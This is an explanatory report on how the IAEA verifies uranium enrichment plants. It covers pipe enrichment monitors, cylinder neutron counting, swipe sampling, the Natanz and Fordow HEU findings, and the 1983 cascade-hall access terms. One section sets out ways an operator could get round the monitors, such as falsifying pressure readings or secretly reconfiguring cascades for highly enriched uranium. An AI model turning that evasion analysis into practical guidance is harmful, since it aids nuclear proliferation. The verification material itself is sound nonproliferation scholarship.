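Suppose the detector counts 35 gamma rays a second, of which 20 are background. Then 15 come from the gas, and the enrichment is 0.2114 × 15 / 0.757, or 4.2%. If the count from the gas doubles to 30 while the pressure stays the same, the enrichment has doubled to 8.4%. If the total count doubles from 35 to 70 and the background is still 20, 50 come from the gas and the enrichment is 14.0%. But if the pressure and the count from the gas both double, the enrichment is still 4.2%, because the pipe holds twice as much gas.

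This measurement depends on knowing the background, part of which comes from uranium stuck to the pipe wall. Those deposits emit the same 186-keV gamma rays as the gas, so the detector can't separate the two signals by energy. But only the gas's signal changes with pressure, which shifts whenever the operator connects or disconnects a cylinder. In the example, a fall from 40 to 20 Torr would reduce the count from 35 to 27.5. At that rate, the count would be 20 at zero pressure, all of it from the deposits and the room. The software fits a straight line through many such readings. The line's slope gives the enrichment, and its value at zero pressure gives the background.

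Lombardi did this with a laboratory pipe that held uranium enriched to 3.3% and had deposits on its walls. The line started at 21 counts a second at zero pressure and rose by 0.65 counts a second for each Torr. At 40 Torr, the deposits and other background therefore produced 21 of the roughly 47 counts a second. Ignoring them would have given an enrichment of 6%.

If the pressure hardly varies, the method fails, and inspectors have to calculate the background from a known enrichment. March-Leuba and colleagues suggest using the declared value. That is reasonable once a laboratory sample has confirmed that value, but otherwise the monitor would be calibrated using the claim it is supposed to check.

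### How well it works

March-Leuba and colleagues tested the instrument in August 2014 on a laboratory loop with gas at five enrichments, from 0.71% to 93.7%. They determined K to within about 2.3% using the 4.62% gas, and found it consistent with the others. They left the 93.7% gas out of their main comparison, partly because its pressure was low and their pressure readings were uncertain by about 1 Torr. An uncertainty of 1 Torr is 2.5% of the reading at 40 Torr but 16% at 6.3 Torr, the lowest pressure they used for this gas. A 16% error would be too large for a U-235 balance, but small enough to distinguish 94% uranium from reactor fuel.

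A related prototype from Los Alamos National Laboratory, installed at Capenhurst in August 2011, did better. It too combined gamma counts with the plant's own pressure reading. Lombardi reports an error well below 1% over almost two months of unattended running. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*, a 2012 presentation on the same trial, confirms that the error was normally below 1%. It also reports unexplained jumps of about 2%, perhaps due to clock errors, and describes the data evaluation as expensive and very slow.

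In January 2016 the IAEA began using OLEM at Natanz in Iran. Iran had agreed with six powers and the European Union in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. OLEM monitored the enrichment level around the clock, but the IAEA still took some samples for laboratory analysis, which was more precise. The agency planned to install OLEM at plants in other countries and take fewer samples there.

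Deposits still add to OLEM's uncertainty over time, and separating their signal from the gas's takes expert analysis, according to *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). PNNL's prototype successor to OLEM has an array of detectors behind two kinds of collimator, shields that admit gamma rays only from certain directions. By comparing the two views, it can measure gas and deposits separately in real time, without waiting for a pressure change. As of January 2026, PNNL planned to test it at an IAEA centre in Britain for several months, long enough for deposits to build up.

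### Counting neutrons from whole cylinders

A pipe monitor can't show which cylinder the uranium ends up in, or whether someone tampers with it later. The IAEA has therefore explored unattended stations that would weigh, identify and measure every cylinder as it moves through a plant. The stations would count neutrons as well as gamma rays, because neutrons escape from the middle of a full cylinder.

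Most of the neutrons come indirectly from uranium-234, a rare isotope that enrichment concentrates along with U-235. It emits alpha particles, some of which strike fluorine atoms in the UF6 and knock out neutrons. If inspectors know the usual ratio of the two isotopes at a plant, they can work out the mass of U-235 from the neutron count. Some of the neutrons also split U-235 atoms, which release several more at once. Detectors that pick out neutrons arriving almost together measure U-235 more directly.

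Smith and colleagues ran a prototype for eight months from April 2015 at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina. They tested two systems side by side, one that counted only neutrons and another that combined them with gamma rays. Across 229 ordinary cylinders, the error in the mass of U-235 was 2.1 to 3.0% for those from a single Urenco plant, but about 7.5% for all suppliers together, because their ratios of uranium-234 to U-235 differed.

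The team then calculated the smallest substitution of depleted uranium for LEU that the stations could detect. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a 90% chance of detection, it was about 8% of a cylinder's LEU for the neutron-only system and about 13% for the combined system. If the station had already scanned the same cylinder and only had to detect changes, the neutron-only system could detect a substitution of less than about 0.5%, which could help with cylinders in long-term storage.

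Load cells and a modem in the prototype failed, a software fault spoiled the data for 14 cylinders, and radiation from cylinders parked nearby disturbed other readings. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a station that checked the model plant's 750 feed loads each year would raise seven or eight false alarms a year. *Gamma-Ray Enrichment Analysis of Field-Trial Data from an Unattended Cylinder Verification Station* (McDonald, Zalavadia and colleagues, 2022) compared several gamma detectors on 268 cylinders from a second trial in 2019.

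### Limiting what leaves the plant

Continuous enrichment readings, like load-cell records, could reveal how well a plant runs. Choosing which pipe to measure limits how much they reveal. In the model plant, each unit header carries the output of ten cascades and 10,000 centrifuges, so a reading there shows only an average, not how any one machine performs.

An instrument can also report less than it measures. CEMO already did this by reporting either that LEU was confirmed or that it was not. Goldston and colleagues propose something similar for the whole plant. Each instrument would store its detailed data and send only two bits, perhaps every six hours. One bit would show whether the instrument was working, and the other would mean either "nominal operation" or "human verification required". The model plant would have 24 OLEMs, on the feed, product and tails headers of its eight units,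 and together they would send 192 bits a day. Goldston and colleagues propose this tentatively and say it needs much more analysis.

Two bits would be enough to warn of highly enriched uranium, but inspectors would need the actual percentages to account for the U-235. They would also have to trust a calculation they could not repeat at headquarters, so they would want to examine the software and seal the computer that runs it. The online enrichment monitor (OLEM) at Natanz provided more information. It stored its results on site, where inspectors could check the enrichment, and transmitted encrypted data.

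An alarm would give only the message "human verification required", so false alarms need to be rare. Baker and colleagues warn that a false alarm would create much work for operators and inspectors and cast unwarranted doubt on the plant. The 24 monitors would send about 35,000 signals a year. If every alarm threshold were three standard deviations above the normal reading, random error alone would cause about 47 false alarms a year. At 4.5 standard deviations, it would cause about one every eight years.

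This is easy for HEU. With a 2% error, a threshold of 20% is 150 standard deviations above a 5% product, so false alarms would come from faults, not chance. The margin is much smaller when the limit is close to normal production. For a plant that runs at 3.5% under a limit of 3.67%, the limit is only about five standard deviations away even with a 1% error.

### How an operator could get round the monitors

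The pressure reading is an obvious target for tampering. According to *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, OLEM's design assumes a signal from a pressure gauge shared with the operator, and the IAEA would like an independent measurement of density. Suppose the pipe contains 20% enriched uranium at 10 Torr, but the operator makes the gauge read 40 Torr. The detector counts as many gamma rays from the gas as it would from 5% enriched uranium at 40 Torr, so the computer reports 5%. March-Leuba and colleagues offer the alternative of a pressure sensor under IAEA seal, which would prevent this.

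At Natanz the IAEA protected the equipment with sealed boxes, special tubing between them and a paint that shows any attempt to break in. Batteries kept it running through power cuts. These protections could not stop Iran from ending the arrangement. In June 2022, during a dispute with the IAEA's governing board, Iran announced that it had shut off two devices used to monitor enrichment there. The IAEA's director general confirmed that OLEM and a flowmeter were among the equipment being removed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). Everyone knew at once that the monitoring had stopped, which was a kind of warning, but the IAEA could no longer measure the enrichment at the pipe.

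A less detectable method would be to keep the HEU out of the monitored pipe. In *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring*, Younkin, March-Leuba and Garner acknowledge that OLEM would not directly detect an operator who isolated one cascade within a unit and used it for HEU. The unit's other nine cascades would still send ordinary LEU through the header, so the measured enrichment would look normal and only the flow would be lower. Measuring the cascades' pooled output protects the operator's secrets, but it also means the monitor can miss a cascade making HEU. On Goldston and colleagues' idealised figures, turning 5% uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes 1,200 SWU, which one of the model plant's cascades delivers in about nine days. The true time would be longer, because a cascade built for LEU is the wrong shape for making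 weapons-grade uranium and the gas would have to pass through more than once.

The operator could get round these monitors, as it could load cells, by declaring a whole unit offline for maintenance, because inspectors would then expect the header to be empty. Goldston and colleagues calculate that the operator could reconnect the unit's ten cascades so that nine raised 5% uranium to about 34% and the tenth raised that to 94%. The unit could make enough for 17 weapons in a month if it were fed by the rest of the plant and ten days' stored product.

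This excuse is more plausible at some plants than at others. Baker and colleagues write that Urenco's centrifuges run for more than ten years without maintenance, that cascades are available about 99% of the time, and that most stoppages last minutes. A unit that went offline for weeks at such a plant would attract attention, but it might not at a new plant that is still starting up or one with unreliable machines.

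Goldston and colleagues suggest further instruments for this case. Cutting into a pipe lets out some UF6, which reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride. A laser beam across the hall might detect the hydrogen fluoride. Cameras could photograph the pipes, and software could compare each picture with the approved layout. The software would report only that something had changed or that people were present, and the pictures would stay in the plant. Several such signals from a unit supposed to be idle would justify an unannounced visit.

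## Wiping surfaces for uranium particles

An operator who makes HEU in an isolated cascade can keep the gas out of the monitored pipe, but some of it will probably escape into the building. Whenever a worker disconnects a cylinder or opens a flange, a little UF6 leaks out, reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny solid particles of uranyl fluoride. Each particle has the same enrichment as the gas it came from. Inspectors therefore wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, called swipes, and laboratories search the dust for uranium that the plant's declared work could not have produced. The IAEA calls this environmental sampling.

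The particles are tiny but numerous. A solid sphere of uranyl fluoride one micrometre across, about a seventieth of the width of a human hair, contains roughly 2.6 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of uranium. *Incorporation of New, Automated Environmental Sampling Systems into Safeguards Approaches* (Boyer, Anheier and colleagues, 2013), a report from four US national laboratories, cites an estimate that a large centrifuge plant leaks about 0.1 kg of UF6 a year. That is enough for 26 trillion such particles, though it is about one part in 90 million of the uranium that the 4-million-SWU model plant receives in a year. If HEU leaked in the same proportion, making one significant quantity would release more than 100 million particles. The true number could be much higher or lower, because it depends on how often workers open the pipes. Ventilation and cleaning also remove dust, but a laboratory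 needs only a few particles.

### From Iraq to the enrichment plants

Inspectors used the method successfully in Iraq in the summer of 1991, when they took samples in and around the country's bombed nuclear sites. *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002), by the head of the agency's Clean Laboratory, reports that some of the uranium matched no material that Iraq had declared. Some was so depleted that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it, which showed that Iraq was enriching uranium by a method no country was known to still use. Further inspections and analyses led Iraq to disclose its enrichment programme.

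In 1996 the IAEA began taking swipe samples at enrichment plants and at hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle highly radioactive material. By the end of 1999 it had sampled 81 facilities, according to Kuhn and Fischer, in *Environmental Sampling Information*. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, ran its own trials in centrifuge plants. One aim was to find out whether swipes could detect HEU in a place that routinely produces very large quantities of LEU, according to *Implementation trial of high performance trace analysis/environmental sampling* (1997).

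Urenco's plant at Capenhurst was a good test because a new set of cascade halls started up there in 1997, and the inspectors could compare their results with a known history. Boyer and colleagues summarise the trial. Sampling began when the halls held only natural uranium and continued as the plant made its first product, at 3.4%, and later raised the enrichment to a maximum of 5.1%. Each step showed up in the particles. Some particles did not fit the known history at first, but the IAEA explained them all.

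### Taking the swipe

At a new site, inspectors first take a large set of baseline samples to learn what the dust normally contains. After that they take fewer, and the IAEA's guidance for a large centrifuge plant is one to three samples a month. Inspectors pick surfaces near places where gas may have escaped, such as the flanges and service connections of a cascade, chemical traps, and the stations where workers connect cylinders. They also wipe service carts and the tools and workbenches in maintenance areas.

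Inspectors can take several swipes from one spot, or wipe several places with the same cloth. Wiping several places makes the cloth more likely to pick up something useful, but nobody can then tell which place a particle came from.

The cloths come from the Clean Laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria, which checks that they carry no uranium and packs them into sealed kits in a room with filtered air. Inspectors may not use a kit if its seal is broken or its expiry date has passed. Before they start, the inspectors wipe their own clothing, because an inspector who handled 90% enriched fuel at a research reactor the day before could bring particles of it into a plant that makes only LEU. If the IAEA finds the same kind of particles on the clothing swipe and in the plant, the inspector may have brought them in.

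Two gloved inspectors then divide the work so that one of them stays clean. Boyer and colleagues describe the routine:

1. The clean inspector spreads aluminium foil on a flat surface and hands a fresh cloth to the other inspector, the collector.
2. The collector wipes the surface and drops the cloth into a small bag that the clean inspector holds open. The clean inspector never touches the used cloth or the collector's gloves.
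3. The clean inspector closes the small bag and puts it in a larger one, which nobody opens before the laboratory does.
4. They repeat this until they have at least four cloths from the sampling point. The kit has spare cloths in case the national authority wants its own samples from the same place.
5. They check the package for radioactivity and take it to Austria or ship it under seal.

This takes 15 to 30 minutes. At Seibersdorf, staff give each sample a code so that other laboratories do not know where it came from. They measure its gamma rays without opening the bag, and use X-ray fluorescence, which can detect less than a microgram of uranium, to decide how to handle the sample and which analyses to order.

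The IAEA then sends cloths to partner laboratories, often using different laboratories for different kinds of analysis. It may also have two laboratories measure cloths from the same place to compare their results. It hides clean cloths and cloths with known traces of uranium among the real samples, so that it can detect when a laboratory reports uranium on a clean cloth or misses it on a prepared one.

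According to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*, an account of a 2021 event, the agency had 24 partner laboratories in 11 countries, which together with Seibersdorf analysed over 400 samples a year. Since the programme began, inspectors had collected about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries.

### Reading the dust

Laboratories can analyse the whole cloth at once or examine its particles one by one. For bulk analysis, they burn the cloth to ash, dissolve the ash and add a known amount of a separated isotope as a tracer. They then extract the uranium and measure it in a thermal ionisation mass spectrometer (TIMS), which uses a hot filament to ionise it. Comparing the sample's isotopes with the tracer gives the total amount of uranium on the cloth, and comparing them with each other gives the uranium's average enrichment.

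The average enrichment of a sample can hide a particle of highly enriched uranium. If a cloth holds 1,000 particles of uranium enriched to 4% and one particle of the same size enriched to 90%, the average is 4.09%, which would look normal at a plant licensed to enrich to 5%. Measuring the particles individually would reveal the 90% one, so the IAEA always orders particle analysis.

In one method, neutrons in a research reactor split some of the U-235 atoms in each particle, and the fragments leave tracks in a detector film. An analyst uses the tracks to locate the particles, picks them up individually and measures them by thermal ionization mass spectrometry (TIMS). The results are very accurate, but the work is slow, so if a swipe carries thousands of particles, the laboratory may measure only a fraction of them. Highly enriched particles leave more tracks than others of the same size, which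 helps the analyst choose which ones to measure.

The alternative is secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS), in which a beam of ions knocks atoms off the particles. Larger, more powerful SIMS instruments, known as LG-SIMS, have made the search much faster. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis*, the European Commission's laboratory in Karlsruhe can locate uranium particles among millions of grains of dust, estimate their enrichment, and then measure all the uranium isotopes precisely in selected particles. All this can take less than 24 hours. The laboratory analyses about 100 samples a year.

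Speed matters because it lets a laboratory examine more particles. If one particle in 1,000 is HEU and the laboratory measures 100 chosen at random, it has about a 10% chance of finding any HEU. If it measures 3,000, the chance is 95%.

Each particle contains enough atoms for a useful measurement. The one-micrometre sphere has about 6.6 billion uranium atoms, and at 4% enrichment about 260 million of them are U-235. The instrument detects only some of these, and the random error falls with the square root of the number it counts. Counting 10,000 U-235 ions gives an error of about 1%, and counting 100 gives about 10%. Even a 10% error is too small for reactor fuel to be mistaken for weapons material.

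Inspectors can learn about the uranium's origin from its minor isotopes. Natural uranium contains practically no uranium-236 (U-236), but reactors produce it in quantity, so its presence suggests that the plant's feed included uranium recovered from spent fuel. Uranium-234 (U-234) is lighter than U-235 and moves up a cascade more readily, leaving the tails especially depleted in it. If an operator enriches old tails again, the product will contain less U-234 than product of the same enrichment made from natural uranium.

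These differences could expose an operator who secretly feeds in tails or recovered uranium. They would not help if the undeclared feed were natural uranium and the product ordinary LEU, because the particles would look the same as those from declared production. Swipes are therefore a strong check on enrichment above the declared level but a weak one on extra production within it.

### How long the results take

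LG-SIMS measurements may take only a day, but shipping, screening and queueing add to the total time. In 2013, Boyer and colleagues reported that partner laboratories could process a swipe within two weeks of receiving it, but that a backlog could delay the results by more than a month. They estimated that shipping, processing and analysis would take at least a month, and concluded that the IAEA could not routinely meet its one-month goal for detecting HEU production this way. Each swipe cost about $1,000, including labour.

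Their report examines two devices that would work at the plant. One, the Aerosol Contaminant Extractor, is about the size of a desktop computer. It draws in about 300 litres of air a minute, gives the dust an electric charge and collects it on silicon plates. In a laboratory test, its plates gathered more than 1,000 times as much uranium as surfaces on which the dust settled. The plates still have to go to a laboratory, but each is exposed for a known period, which shows when its particles were in the air.

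The other device, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was developing, would analyse dust on site. A laser vaporises a tiny spot of the sample, and two more lasers measure how much light the U-235 and uranium-238 in the vapour absorb. It can make up to a million measurements an hour. Boyer and colleagues accept that such devices may be less accurate than swipes. They suggest that if one finds something suspicious, inspectors should take many swipes and ask the laboratories to analyse them urgently.

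A more recent method would speed up the laboratory work. Chasse (2025), in *High-Throughput Isotopic Analysis of Uranium Particles*, interviewed three scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory who had tried the method on uranium particles about one micrometre across. A very hot gas turns each particle into a burst of ions, and an instrument sorts the ions by how long they take to reach a detector. The instrument can measure thousands of particles in minutes.

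The Oak Ridge team presents this as a way to choose particles for slower, more accurate measurement. In its tests, the team could tell groups of particles apart if their ratios of U-235 to U-238 differed by about a factor of ten. The ratio is more than 200 times as high in uranium enriched to 90% as in uranium enriched to 4%, so HEU would be obvious at an ordinary LEU plant. But the ratios at 60% and 83.7%, the two levels at issue in Iran in 2023, differ only by a factor of 3.4.

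### Natanz, 2003: particles older than the plant

Between March and June 2003, inspectors took baseline samples at a pilot enrichment plant that Iran was completing at Natanz. Swipes from its chemical traps contained HEU particles. The IAEA told Iran about the particles on 11 June, two weeks before Iran put UF6 into the plant's first centrifuge, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). The plant's declared operation therefore could not have produced the particles.

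The two obvious explanations were that Iran had secretly enriched uranium somewhere else and contaminated the equipment, and that the equipment had arrived from abroad with HEU already on it. Both contradicted Iran's statement in February that it had developed its centrifuges from published information and computer simulations and had tested them without nuclear material.

The centrifuges were also evidence against this account. IAEA centrifuge experts visited in June, recognised an early European design and judged that nobody could have reached that level of development without testing machines with UF6. In August Iranian officials said they had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987 and had bought components abroad. They still denied testing the machines with UF6.

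Iran later dropped that denial too. According to the IAEA's report of November 2004, Iran said it had first fed UF6 into a centrifuge in 1999, at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, and had run up to 19 machines there with nuclear material in 2002. Iran refused to let inspectors take swipes at the workshop in March 2003, and by the time it agreed, in August, it had altered the premises considerably. The IAEA concluded that Iran had renovated part of the workshop to prevent inspectors from detecting the use of nuclear material.

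Inspectors had found LEU and HEU particles at places where Iran had made, used or stored centrifuge parts. Iran said the particles came from imported components and that it had never used centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond 1.2%. To trace the HEU, the IAEA needed samples from the suspected source. The IAEA reported in September 2005 that inspectors had returned that January to locations in another country connected with the components. In May 2005 the agency received centrifuge components from another member state. Goldschmidt (2005), then the IAEA's head of safeguards, told its governing board that analysing swipes from them would take about two months.

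The comparison largely supported Iran's account. The 2005 *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* said that the results "tend, on balance, to support" a foreign origin for most of the HEU, and credited Pakistan's active cooperation. Nuclear Engineering International, citing the Washington Post, reported that scientists had matched the HEU to centrifuge equipment that Pakistan had handed over.

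The LEU was harder to explain. Lewis (2005), an arms-control analyst, noted that the imported components carried both LEU and HEU, while those made in Iran carried mostly LEU. He also quoted a diplomat close to the IAEA who thought the LEU question would probably never be solved. The IAEA reported in 2006 that it was still looking for the source of the LEU and of some of the HEU.

The swipes had therefore proved that Iran's original declarations were incomplete, but not that Iran had made HEU. Many people could easily have concluded from the first results that Iran had made it, and showing that this was probably wrong took about two years and another government's help.

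### Fordow, 2023: particles at 83.7%

Twenty years later, Iran was openly making HEU. Since November 2022 it had been using two linked cascades at Fordow, an underground plant, to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. On 21 January 2023, inspectors discovered that Iran had changed the connections between the cascades without notice, as the IAEA reported on 1 February. On 22 January, the inspectors took swipes at the point where the plant samples its product.

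Some of the particles contained up to 83.7% U-235, close to the 90% typical of weapons. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (28 February 2023), Iran replied to the finding on 20 February. The IAEA therefore had its results within 29 days of taking the swipes, narrowly meeting its one-month goal.

Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations" in enrichment, either when it began 60% production in November or when it replaced a feed cylinder. This is physically plausible. If the feed slows while the centrifuges keep spinning, the gas still inside continues to separate, and the enrichment at the top of the cascade can rise for a while. A small leak at such a moment could leave thousands of particles. But a deliberate attempt to make 84% uranium could have left the same particles, so inspectors can't tell from them whether the enrichment was intended.

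On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November. The uranium in it was still enriched to no more than 60%. This ruled out a large amount of more highly enriched material in the cylinder, but not a small amount. By mid-February the cascades had produced 19.2 kg of UF6. If 100 g of that had been enriched to 83.7% and the rest to exactly 60%, the average would have been 60.12%. An operator who wanted to keep the more enriched gas would in any case have collected it in another cylinder.

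The IAEA therefore also examined Iran's operating records and compared them with its own measurements. On 30 March 2023 it told Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with the explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage, according to its May report. It had found no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium above 60% at Fordow. It still needed the results of the yearly inventory to confirm that nobody had diverted material. In September the IAEA reported that the initial results showed no diversion and that it had accepted Iran's explanation.

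The quantities make a large hidden stock unlikely. The 19.2 kg of UF6 that Iran declared as twelve weeks' output contained about 7.8 kg of U-235, less than a third of a significant quantity of HEU. Iran could not have diverted much of the cascades' capacity without a visible drop in output. The swipes showed that uranium enriched to 83.7% existed at Fordow, and weighing, sampling and plant records provided the evidence that there was little of it.

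### What the particles cannot settle

At both plants inspectors had to work out how old the particles were, because a particle may come from work done last week or decades ago. At Varamin, another site in Iran, the government demolished most of the buildings in 2004. Inspectors who took samples there in 2020 still found processed uranium, according to an IAEA report of March 2023.

Radioactive decay can sometimes date a particle. In plutonium, americium-241 builds up at a known rate after chemical purification, and laboratories can measure it in single particles. The IAEA says that particle analysis can also indicate the age of uranium, but U-234 decays to thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,000 years, so a small particle contains very little thorium to measure. In a one-micrometre particle of uranium enriched to 4%, about six or seven atoms would decay this way in a year, compared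 with nearly 200 at 90%, where the uranium is much richer in U-234. Laboratories therefore have practically no hope of dating a small particle of LEU this way, but a better chance with a large particle of HEU.

Inspectors can narrow down when particles arrived by swiping the same surfaces again, because a kind of particle missing from earlier swipes probably arrived after them. This works best at a plant with a clean history. If the dust already contains HEU, a few new HEU particles may not attract attention, and the operator could attribute them to the old contamination.

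Particles also move between buildings. Boyer and colleagues mention a centrifuge plant where swipes picked up undeclared enriched uranium that had come from a decommissioned gaseous diffusion plant next door. The IAEA does not base a conclusion on a single particle, but one may lead it to take more samples and ask questions. An operator can make particles harder to find by washing surfaces or replacing floors and walls. But it is difficult to clean every surface that gas might have reached, and extensive renovation before a visit is itself suspicious, as it was at Kalaye.

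### What a swipe may disclose

Urenco appears comfortable with swipes. Its safeguards expert Peter Friend said that if the company were making HEU, there would be "a very high chance" of finding out from environmental samples. According to Boyer and colleagues, Urenco trusted swipes more than the continuous enrichment monitor CEMO, which had given a few false alarms. An operator has an interest in praising a method that clears it, but the Capenhurst trial supports Urenco's view. Urenco's comfort with swipes is also some evidence that it did not think they endangered its valuable centrifuge secrets.

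Swipes reveal more than whether a plant has made HEU. At Capenhurst they showed how the product's enrichment had changed over time, which might interest a competitor. Finding U-236 could show that a customer had supplied recovered uranium. An expert with particles from several points in a cascade might try to estimate how much each stage enriches the gas, although leaks and mixing would make the estimate rough.

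The design of the rotor is better protected, because the dust outside the casing comes mainly from leaks and ordinary wear. Workshops present a greater risk, because inspectors may wipe dismantled equipment in maintenance and decontamination areas, where dust could contain metal or fibre from centrifuge parts. Laboratories can identify such materials by using an electron microscope with an X-ray detector to determine which elements a particle contains.

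Some of the IAEA's procedures limit this risk. The codes hide the origin of a sample from partner laboratories, though not from the IAEA staff who interpret the results. The spare swipes let a national authority analyse the same dust and learn what the inspectors are likely to find. At a Russian-designed plant in Shaanxi, China, the IAEA collects particles on filters in specially installed holders, which fixes the collection points in advance. It is unclear whether the IAEA chose this arrangement to protect secrets.

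Published descriptions of the method also do not make clear whether the IAEA forbids laboratories from looking for centrifuge materials in swipes from enrichment plants. Such a rule would barely affect the search for HEU, which requires measuring only the uranium isotopes. But it could hinder other investigations, because elements mixed with the uranium may help show which process a particle came from.

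In the Natanz case, swipes may also have disclosed information about a country that had not agreed to inspection of its enrichment plants. If the match with Pakistani equipment was correct, swipes taken in Iran had picked up traces of HEU from Pakistan, which was outside the NPT. An operator can negotiate which surfaces inspectors wipe in its own building, but not on equipment it has sold or thrown away.

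## Why inspectors still enter the cascade hall

An inspector who wipes the flange of a cascade has to stand among the centrifuges, close to the operator's most valuable secrets. Governments, operators and inspectorates argued for more than a decade over whether to allow such access. The terms they agreed on in 1983 still govern visits to many centrifuge plants.

### Turned away at Almelo

In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from a video series on the history of safeguards, a former IAEA official recalls the dispute. His inspectors went to Almelo, a Urenco plant in the Netherlands, and asked to go in. The plant refused, and "all hell" broke loose. He says inspectors were welcome to work outside, but from there they could not assure anyone that uranium wasn't being diverted or enriched further. They also had fewer instruments than inspectors have now, because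 continuous enrichment monitors and swipes came to enrichment plants only in the 1990s.

In November 1980 the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom (Menzel, 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). All six had centrifuge technology. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2009) lists the project's four aims: to verify as effectively as possible, to keep inspectors from acquiring sensitive technology, to limit the intrusion and cost for operators, and to use few inspectors. Frequent access to the cascade hall would make verification more effective but work against the other three aims.

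The negotiators disagreed about what safeguards were for. West Germany and Japan disputed the American view that inspectors should look for undeclared activities as well as check declared uranium. Urenco's three governments also quarrelled among themselves. Using released government documents, Walker (2017) found in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that by late 1981 the Dutch were threatening to settle terms for Almelo on their own, against the British and West German positions. Walker accepts the partnership may have delayed a settlement for Almelo, but thinks the joint result was worth more than a separate Dutch deal would have been.

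### From 290 combinations to ten strategies

*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American paper for the project, set out the choices systematically. It used the example of a centrifuge plant that the United States was building near Portsmouth, Ohio. The plant was planned to have eight process buildings, each with 48 cascades.

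The team asked which radiation monitor to use, whether it should be fixed or portable, who should install or carry it, and where it should go. It could go on the floor among the cascades, in the service bays at the ends of the building, on the overhead cranes, on the roof or in ports cut through the wall. Its purpose could be either to rule out HEU or to check that the declared stock of LEU was complete. These choices gave 290 combinations.

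Of these, the team judged 171 irrelevant to its purpose, 26 impracticable and 9 ineffective. It grouped the remaining 84 into 14 strategies by how much access they needed. It then merged similar strategies, added two that combined fixed and portable instruments, and ended with ten.

| Instruments | Estimated access to the building |
|---|---|
| Fixed monitors that inspectors install | Every three to twelve months |
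| Portable instruments that inspectors use | Weekly to monthly |
| Both together | Every three months |
| Monitors on the roof or in wall ports | Little or none in routine use |
| Instruments that the operator installs or carries | Little or none in routine use |

The options in the last two rows would have suited operators best. The team considered having a plant employee carry a camera along a route that the inspector dictated, with a clock to check the walking times. It also considered a cart that counted the turns of its wheels and detected electronic markers as it passed them. It rejected both because the operator would control all the equipment and could misrepresent where it was or what it was measuring. Sealed detectors with encrypted location devices stayed on the list, although the team called them the most technically difficult option and doubted they were feasible.

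Monitors on the roof or in the walls avoided that problem, but they relied on assumptions about the building. Gordon and colleagues warned that inspectors might still have to go inside occasionally to check those assumptions. If the operator rearranged the equipment or added shielding, inspectors could draw the wrong conclusions from a detector calibrated for the hall's known layout.

The team also rejected relying on visual inspection alone, because inspectors would have to visit often and, once in the hall, would learn more with a detector. The team said it had not established how well any of the ten strategies would work. The United States abandoned the unfinished plant in 1985, with more than 1,300 centrifuges installed.

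### Why the project chose short-notice visits

The project reached its conclusion on 4 February 1983, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. It recommended checks outside the cascade halls and limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA), in which inspectors occasionally visit the halls at short notice. During these visits they would also use a radiation detector to confirm that the product was below 20% U-235.

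The participants had agreed that making HEU was a greater danger than diverting LEU, which made occasional visits more attractive. An operator making HEU has to alter the pipework and leave it that way until production ends. Inspectors can therefore find the changes by visiting at any time before then, as long as the operator can't predict the day.

Access is less useful against secret production of extra LEU. According to Gordon and colleagues, inspectors could find an unrecorded feed cylinder or withdrawal point during a visit, but the enrichment itself would look normal because the cascades would be operating as designed.

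The operator has two hours between the request and the inspectors' entry. Laughter explains that the project's participants thought this was long enough to protect proprietary information but too short to remove all evidence of cheating. A worker can cover a display in a minute, but disconnecting pipes that contain UF6 takes longer and leaves particles behind.

The project also aimed for all holders of centrifuge technology to accept the same approach. A company that opened its halls would bear a risk that competitors with closed halls avoided.

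### What happens on a visit

In 2009 Durst and colleagues reported that the IAEA typically made 4 to 14 of these visits a year to a plant. Inspectors notify the national authority and usually ask to be in the hall within two hours. Under the model safeguards agreement, routine inspections cover only agreed strategic points, so much of the inspectors' route is set in advance.

Inspectors compare the cascade hall with albums of reference photographs. They look for pipes that would connect cascades in series, and for equipment that could feed uranium into the hall or withdraw it there. Between inspections, the plant keeps the albums in an enclosure that the IAEA and the national authority have both sealed, so neither can change the pictures without the other noticing.

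This comparison works only if inspectors can follow the pipes. Durst and colleagues advise designers to label and colour-code the pipes and run them overhead in plain view or below the floor under removable covers. They also advise against cellars and other concealed spaces next to the hall, because these would attract suspicion.

The inspectors may also hold a detector against the pipes and take swipes for laboratories to analyse. The detector is sometimes little use. Laughter reports that at Gronau the IAEA struggled with deposits in narrow pipes, extremely low gas pressure and the short time available on a visit. The IAEA's criteria also provide for gas samples from the hall, but Durst and colleagues write that operators seldom allow them, so inspectors take samples elsewhere or rely on swipes.

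The rotors, bearings and scoops stay inside their casings, and operators may cover instrument displays. National authorities generally do not allow surveillance cameras in the hall. Capenhurst, however, installed video cameras in places that inspectors could not see during their visits.

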